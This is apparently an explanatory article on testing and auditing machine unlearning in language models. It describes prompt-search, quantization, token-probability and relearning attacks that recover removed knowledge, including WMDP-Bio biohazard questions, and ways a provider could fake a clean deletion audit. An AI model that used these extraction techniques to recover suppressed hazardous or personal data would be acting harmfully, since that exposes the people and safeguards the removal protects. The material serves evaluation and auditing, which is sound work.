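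The table also can't show which method removes knowledge best, because the main results don't include a retrained model. SimNPO looks worst here, but it came first in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, which gave higher scores for similarity to a retrained model. A retrained model might also produce many of the answers under this attack by guessing. GradDiff's figure may be low partly because the method removes too much, a problem Dorna and colleagues had found.

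The model writing the prompts also had the correct answer, so it could include hints. This matters most for the tests on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. On 100 of its questions, REBEL raised the success rate from 32% to 93% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with IdkNLL, and from 22% to 33% for one unlearned with SimNPO. The search favoured prompts that made the correct option more likely, and with enough attempts it might lead even a model that lacks the knowledge to pick that option. Running the same search for a wrong option would test this. If it succeeded about as often, the 93% would measure how easily prompts can steer the model, not how much knowledge it retained.

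Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, August 2026) used a similar attack to compare four unlearning methods on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They asked 40 questions about two authors in the TOFU dataset in eight styles, such as role play and claims of authority, and rewrote the prompts that failed. The attack's average success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

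These figures suggest that unlearning achieved almost nothing, but the scoring was lenient. A reply counted as a leak if the scoring model gave it more than 0.2 out of 1. A person checked ten replies and found that the automatic verdict was right for seven. Two of the errors were false alarms, and the third was a real leak that scored 0.19.

The researchers' main example also shows why a test needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. After SimNPO, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model with no training data about him could guess that from his surname. Their main results compare the methods only with the original model, so they don't show how many of the other successes were guesses.

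When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages without any adversarial wording, they counted leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies. They scored these replies differently from the English ones, using word overlap, so the results are not directly comparable. Word overlap could miss a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese unless they translated the reference answers too.

### Compressing and inspecting the weights

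Operators often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. This can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3 at one decimal place, so the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that low-precision quantization restored much of the text that unlearning had removed.

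Compression recovers some kinds of removed material more than others. When Hu and colleagues compressed models that had unlearned invented personal details, compression alone recovered little. Because the effect varies, testers should test the compressed version that users will receive.

Hu and colleagues recovered much more by inspecting token probabilities. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on 400 invented people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, then applied five unlearning methods. Three of these were based on gradient ascent, which often made the correct characters the least likely ones of the right kind, and so made them identifiable.

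The 97% recovery of postcodes mentioned earlier comes from this test. The score counts matching characters, and the postcode test covered only five people. One wrong character out of 30 would account for the missing 3%, so the result shows that the weakness exists but is a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

To attack a model trained to refuse, Hu and colleagues restricted its output to characters that could form a valid answer and took the most likely ones. The error score for birth years then fell from 0.82 to 0.03, where zero means full recovery. This approach worked less well against NPO, although a wider search still came closer to the correct postcodes than random guessing.

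These results are easier to interpret than those of the prompt searches. The researchers knew the questions and the form of the answers, but the recovery procedure didn't use the private values. They also applied the gradient-ascent test to a model trained without data about the people to be forgotten. That model's scores stayed the same for postcodes and insurance numbers and changed only slightly for the other details, so the procedure wasn't creating the answers.

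### Training the model again

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a small amount of further training. It is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, but only if the further training didn't itself teach that knowledge. If a tester trains a model on a list of phone numbers and then asks for those numbers, the model would produce them even if its earlier training had never included them.

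In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, trained them on some of the removed facts, and tested whether other, related ones came back. The tested facts couldn't be inferred from the training facts, so recovering them indicates that unlearning had left them in the weights.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to unlearn 200 phone numbers. A tester retrains the model on 100 of them and asks for the other 100. The share of correct answers rises from 5% before the retraining to 60% after it. The tester then gives the same training to a model that has never seen any of the numbers, and its score rises from 0% to 2%. Almost all of the unlearned model's improvement therefore comes from knowledge it already had. Asking for the 100 numbers used in the retraining would have hidden this difference,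 because both models could have learned them during the test.

Training on unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia, is another way to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. In their relearning test, Rybak and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps on some of the forgotten data, so their results mix the two.

The result of a recovery test includes how much retraining the unlearned model needed, as in the token counts for SGTM and DETER. The useful comparison is with a model that never learned the removed material. If both need about the same amount of text to learn it, there is little sign of hidden knowledge in the unlearned model.

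### Controls and budgets

A tester can combine several controls, and the same attack should be used on every model in the comparison.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Original model | An attack too weak to reveal knowledge that is certainly there |
| Model retrained without the forget set | Guesses, and facts learned from other documents |
| Another model never exposed to the data | Guesses, when retraining costs too much |
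| Search aimed at a wrong answer | Prompts that supply the answer or steer the model towards it |
| Removed facts left out of further training | Knowledge taught by the test |
| Human check of a sample of replies | Errors in automatic scoring |
| Test of the model's other abilities | A model that hides the answer only because it no longer works |

The best comparison is a model retrained without the removed material, since it has the same design and otherwise the same training data. If retraining is impossible, the tester can use a similar model from before the data existed, or add invented records to the original model's training data and train a second, smaller model without them. Neither is a perfect substitute, because a different model may be better or worse at guessing material it hasn't seen.

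A recovery test should include a check that the model still works, because a broken model also reveals nothing. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) scored about 26% on WMDP-Bio, close to chance, regardless of the number of attempts. But its free-form answers were gibberish, and when the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

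A report of the test should state the number of prompts and answers per question, the sampling settings, the amount of further training, and whether the attacker knew the answer. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "no leak found" means the tester asked one question or a million. REBEL allowed up to 4,220 prompts for each of 400 questions, or nearly 1.7 million requests per method, although the search for each question stopped once it succeeded.

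### When users can only send questions

An operator that hosts its own model can reasonably disregard attacks on the weights if its aim is to stop ordinary users from seeing the material, because outsiders can only send questions. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient against casual questions, but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. A hosted model therefore still has to pass the tests with rephrased questions, repeated sampling and automated search.

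The operator can make those attacks harder by limiting requests, fixing the sampling settings and withholding token probabilities. Request limits are less reliable when an attacker uses many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported. The operator should choose the test budget with such an attacker in mind.

Some tests on the weights are relevant even if no intruder obtains them. An operator that compresses its model to save money needs the compression test, and one that offers fine-tuning needs the relearning test, because customers could use fine-tuning to recover removed material. An operator that might later publish the weights should run all the tests first.

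The reply also doesn't show that the data is gone. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous, for example, also covers extracting data from the weights. If the model passes only the question-based tests, the operator can record how many attempts the safeguards withstood, and should label the result as suppression.

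## Proving a deletion to someone outside the company

A company that reports a deletion controls the model and the logs, and usually chooses the tests. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a provider could publish only the tests that went well. The risk grows with the number of tests. If a botched deletion has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An outsider should therefore ask for the list of tests before anyone runs them.

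What outsiders can check depends on their access.

| Who | What they can usually inspect | What they can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| User | Replies from the app, an export of her data, the company's written answer | What is in the logs, backups and weights |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows, which may include the weights and training data | Anything the company leaves out |
| Data protection regulator | Under the GDPR, all information it needs for its work, and the company's premises and equipment | Copies that nobody has disclosed or that are outside its reach |

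The GDPR makes the company responsible for showing that it complied, so it can't wait for someone to prove the data is still there.

### What membership inference can show

A user who can only send questions has to judge the model by its replies. Membership inference checks whether the model's loss on a record is unusually low, since a model usually predicts its training text better than similar text it wasn't trained on. A strong version called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) trains comparison models with and without the record. Suppose the loss on a medical letter is about 2.0 in models that trained on it and 3.0 in models that didn't. A loss of 2.1 in the audited model suggests that it trained on the letter.

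A company may report that membership inference does no better than chance after unlearning. This is evidence of deletion only if the same attack worked beforehand. An attack that couldn't detect the text in question in the original model would also find nothing if the company had left the model unchanged. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes membership inference signals on language models as weak and confounded. For example, if all the "unseen" texts in a test are recent, the attack may be detecting their age.

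The tester also needs to know how often the attack raises a false alarm, and measuring that requires models trained without the record. For a large language model, training even one takes as much computation as the full retraining the company wanted to avoid.

A model can also still answer correctly when the attack's score is near chance. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that removed medical questions from a model and from its memory store. The attack's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance, but the model still answered 73% of those questions correctly. That doesn't prove the removal failed, because the model may have known some of the answers from other medical texts.

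A user can get better evidence by planting a canary, such as a random six-digit code, in her documents before uploading them. If the company later claims to have removed the documents, but its model ranks her code first among the million possible codes, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. The test requires token probabilities, which many services withhold. A poor rank wouldn't prove removal, because the model may never have memorised the code or the company may have filtered it.

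### Faking a clean result

A provider controls all of its model's replies, so it can fake the pattern that a test looks for. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such fakes for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*.

One fake handles requests to remove individual images. It keeps a list of them, and when a tester submits an image on the list, it returns the model's prediction for another image that belongs to the same category but was never in the training data. The model processes all other images as usual, and its weights don't change. The other fake handles requests to remove a whole category, such as every photograph of one person. It retrains only the model's final layer to give confused answers about that category, so the earlier layers process the photographs as before.

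The researchers ran three tests on these fakes, measuring accuracy, membership inference with LiRA, and changes in predicted probabilities. Averaged over three datasets, the fakes passed 97.0% of the time for whole categories and 97.7% for individual images. The list matches only exact copies, so an auditor might detect this version by slightly cropping each image. However, a provider could write a list that also matches altered copies.

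Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the models' internal activations instead:

1. Run the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the forget set and on an equal number of retained records.
2. For each record, measure four changes between the models: which units respond most strongly, the direction of the whole list of activations, which other records have the most similar activations, and how closely the record still resembles others in its category.
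3. Subtract the average change for the retained records from the average change for the forget set. This cancels out changes that affect the whole model.
4. Shuffle the two groups many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.
5. Accept the deletion if the second-largest of the four differences is bigger than chance would explain, so that one odd measurement can't decide the result.

To compare similar records, the auditor could list a record's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If six appear in both lists, the lists contain 14 different records in total, so the change is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.

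The method accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a category and 94.9% of those of individual images. It rejected more than 99% of fake removals, but this was an easy test because the fakes left the activations that the method examines unchanged. A provider who knew the method could try to change those activations. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take much more work, since the provider doesn't know which retained records the auditor will use.

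A bigger weakness is that the method often accepts incomplete deletions. When the researchers removed only 75% of the images requested for deletion, it accepted the result in 84% of cases for a category and 65% for individual images.

The auditor can work without seeing the weights or training logs, but both models must run in software that reports their activations accurately. Zhou and colleagues assume this condition is met and don't address whether the audited model is the one customers use. The company also has to keep the original model until the audit is finished. The method took 4.4 seconds in one test, so the audit itself needn't cause much delay. The researchers haven't yet extended the method to models that generate text.

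### The log-probability gap

For language models, Tiwary and colleagues measure how much less likely the removed answer has become. They compare the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of the answer, then average over the tokens:

G = average of [ log p(token, original model) − log p(token, unlearned model) ]

If the original model gives each token of a phone number a probability of 0.8 and the unlearned model gives each one 0.02, G = ln(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7. For a retained address whose token probabilities go from 0.8 to 0.75, G is about 0.06. The researchers define auditability as the chance that a randomly chosen removed answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means the gap separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all.

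The change that helps a company demonstrate a deletion can also reveal who asked for it. If a clinic's chatbot starts refusing to answer or producing nonsense whenever someone mentions a particular person, an outsider may guess that she was a patient and had her data removed. To measure this risk, the researchers tested whether software could use signs such as refusals and repeated phrases to distinguish replies about removed people from replies about people who had never been in the data.

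The table shows results for six of the eleven unlearning methods they tested, each used to remove 10% of TOFU's invented authors from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting | Other knowledge kept | Request hidden | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
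| NPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| UNDIAL | 0.76 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| CEU, which trains the model to avoid the correct token | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

RMU and WGA left clear evidence for the company but made the removed people easy to spot. Gradient ascent and CEU hid the requests better but left weaker evidence and badly damaged the model. NPO and UNDIAL show that a method can both hide a request and leave evidence of it, though they erased much of the model's other knowledge.

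A high auditability score shows that the model changed more on the requested data than elsewhere, but not that it resembles a model retrained without that data. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers calculated four versions of the gap and reported the best one for each method.

When a deletion method produces weak evidence, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage that widens the gap to 6, which makes the average token about 400 times less likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). This raised gradient ascent's auditability from 0.62 to 1.00. But a model retrained without the deleted data would probably show a much smaller gap, because it could still guess many ordinary words in an answer. The extra training therefore strengthens the evidence without necessarily bringing the model closer to a retrained one.

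A wider gap also makes the removed people easier to spot, so the researchers add a sampler that hides it:

1. The original model, which still has the removed data in its weights, drafts a reply.
2. The software calculates the gap for that draft, using both models.
3. If the gap is small, the user receives the draft.
4. If it is large, the software blocks the draft's content words and asks the original model to try again, up to three times.
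5. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

This raised the average score across the eleven methods from 0.75 to 0.99 for hiding requests and from 0.63 to 0.96 for other knowledge. It worked less well on news articles in which the removed and retained material overlapped, where the score for other knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

With this sampler, the unlearned model only helps filter the output of a model that still has the data, so the data is suppressed rather than deleted. The service depends on the original weights, so the company can't delete them and the exposure window stays open. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained either model's weights might use the gap to extract the removed data. An auditor who receives a high auditability score should therefore ask which model writes the replies.

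The sampler can also replace a true statement with a false one. When the researchers asked whether an invented geologist held a teaching post, the original model correctly named her university. The sampler's reply denied that she had ties to any educational institution. If she were real, the company would have replaced accurate personal data with inaccurate data.

### Auditing the procedure

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) argues that an auditor can't tell from a model's weights alone which data produced them. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model at all.

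In the earlier example, a model with one weight learns an average. A training batch with the numbers 3 and 9 pulls the weight towards 6, and so does a batch with 5 and 7. If someone asks the company to remove the 9, the company can show the auditor a false training log that lists 5 and 7 at that step. The auditor repeats the step and gets the same weight. With a large model, the two batches only have to produce nearly the same weights, because the auditor must allow for the same calculation giving slightly different results on different machines.

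Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the company followed a particular procedure. If that procedure is retraining, the auditor has to confirm that the dataset omits the record, that the run used this dataset, and that the service now uses the resulting weights. Before training starts, the company should also fix the dataset and the order of the batches by giving the auditor a hash of both, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters either one. This prevents the company from searching for convenient batches afterwards.

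### Proofs of training and secure hardware

So that an auditor can check the procedure, a company can save checkpoints throughout training, along with the batches it used between them. The auditor then reruns a random selection of the stretches between checkpoints. If the company has falsified 100 of 1,000 stretches and the auditor can recognise a false one, rerunning 30 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). But a single letter may affect only one stretch, and 30 checks would have only a 3% chance of including it. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing widespread cheating than at confirming the removal of one record.

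A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that lets the auditor check every step of a calculation without repeating it or seeing the data. The company would prove that a stated training program, applied to a dataset with hash X, produced weights with hash Y, and that the user's record isn't in the dataset. Checking the proof is quick, but producing one typically takes orders of magnitude more computation than the training. If the factor were 1,000 (an invented figure), proving a 15-minute unlearning run would take more than ten days on the same machines, and proving a 60-day training run would take 164 years. The proof may also rule out only exact copies of the record, in which case a copy with one comma missing could still be in the dataset.

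Secure hardware offers another form of evidence, called attestation. The processor runs the training program in an isolated area, calculates the program's hash, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The program can add the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights to the signed message. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that the program's hash matches code the auditor has read. Training runs much faster than with a zero-knowledge proof, but the company needs suitable processors, and the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's isolation.

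Both techniques only verify a particular run. A company could give an auditor a perfect proof that it trained a new model without the letter and still keep the old model on another server. Attestation can also cover the live service if the hardware signs each reply together with a hash of the weights that produced it. A user would then know which model answered her, but not whether the company had deleted the old one.

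The main exception is cryptographic erasure, which works here only if neither the key nor a readable copy of the old weights ever left the secure hardware.

### A deletion report

Since no single test or proof covers a whole system, a deletion report has to combine several kinds of evidence. Xu and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a deletion has passed. Before testing, the people judging it set limits on three scores:

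V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p,  Q(h) ≥ η,  D(h) ≤ κ

V measures how much of the removed item's influence remains on route p, under access or attack condition a, at time h after the removal. Q measures how well the system still does its work, and D measures how much its unrelated behaviour has changed. Every score must stay within its limit. Nine routes, four conditions and three test dates give 108 values of V, and the deletion fails if any one of them is outside its limit, even if the average is excellent. Inspections must also confirm that the stored copies are gone. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported, not failed.

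Xu and colleagues group the evidence into six kinds. The examples below continue the case of the user who pasted a medical letter into a chat on 1 March and deleted the chat on 10 March.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Whether the item still has influence | Ask repeatedly about the letter |
| Specificity | Whether unrelated material has changed | Ask about the same illness without mentioning the user |
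| Utility | Whether the system still works | Repeat the usual performance tests |
| Robustness | Whether the removal withstands attempts to recover the item | Search automatically for prompts and compress the model |
| Persistence | Whether the removal lasts | Test again after the next round of training |
| Completeness | Whether the tests cover every location and route | Compare the tests with the inventory |

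Suppose the provider had also copied the letter into a fine-tuning dataset and put the resulting model into service. After the user's request, it repeats the fine-tuning without the letter and switches to the new model on 20 May. An independent auditor then reports on 1 June:

| Location | What the provider did | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history and request log | Purged both by 31 March | Auditor searched both | Verified |
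| Backups | Let the last copy expire on 27 April | Auditor restored the remaining backups and searched them | Verified |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Removed the letter and one duplicate | Auditor searched for exact and similar text | Verified |
| New model | Repeated the fine-tuning | Auditor supervised the run, and recovery tests found nothing | Verified |
| Live service | Switched to the new model | Auditor compared its replies with the new model's | Verified for 1 June |
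| Compressed version of the new model | Built it for a phone app | None yet | Untested |
| Old model and its checkpoints | Reported deleting them on 21 May | Provider's own log | Untested |
| Contractor that labelled chats | Asked it to delete its copy | An email saying "done" | Out of reach |
| Old model's replies, saved by other users | Nothing it could do | None | Out of reach |

The deletion as a whole hasn't passed, because four locations lack the necessary evidence and nobody can test persistence until the provider trains the model again. Xu and colleagues call a claim "boundary-limited" if it involves copies that the operator can't change or check. If the auditor later finds an old checkpoint, the claim's status should change to "failed".

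The provider can still truthfully tell the user that it removed the letter from its chat records, backups and training data, and that an auditor confirmed this and found no trace of the letter in the new model. It should add that nobody has tested the phone version or confirmed that the old model was deleted, and that it can't check the contractor's copy or recall replies that other people have saved.
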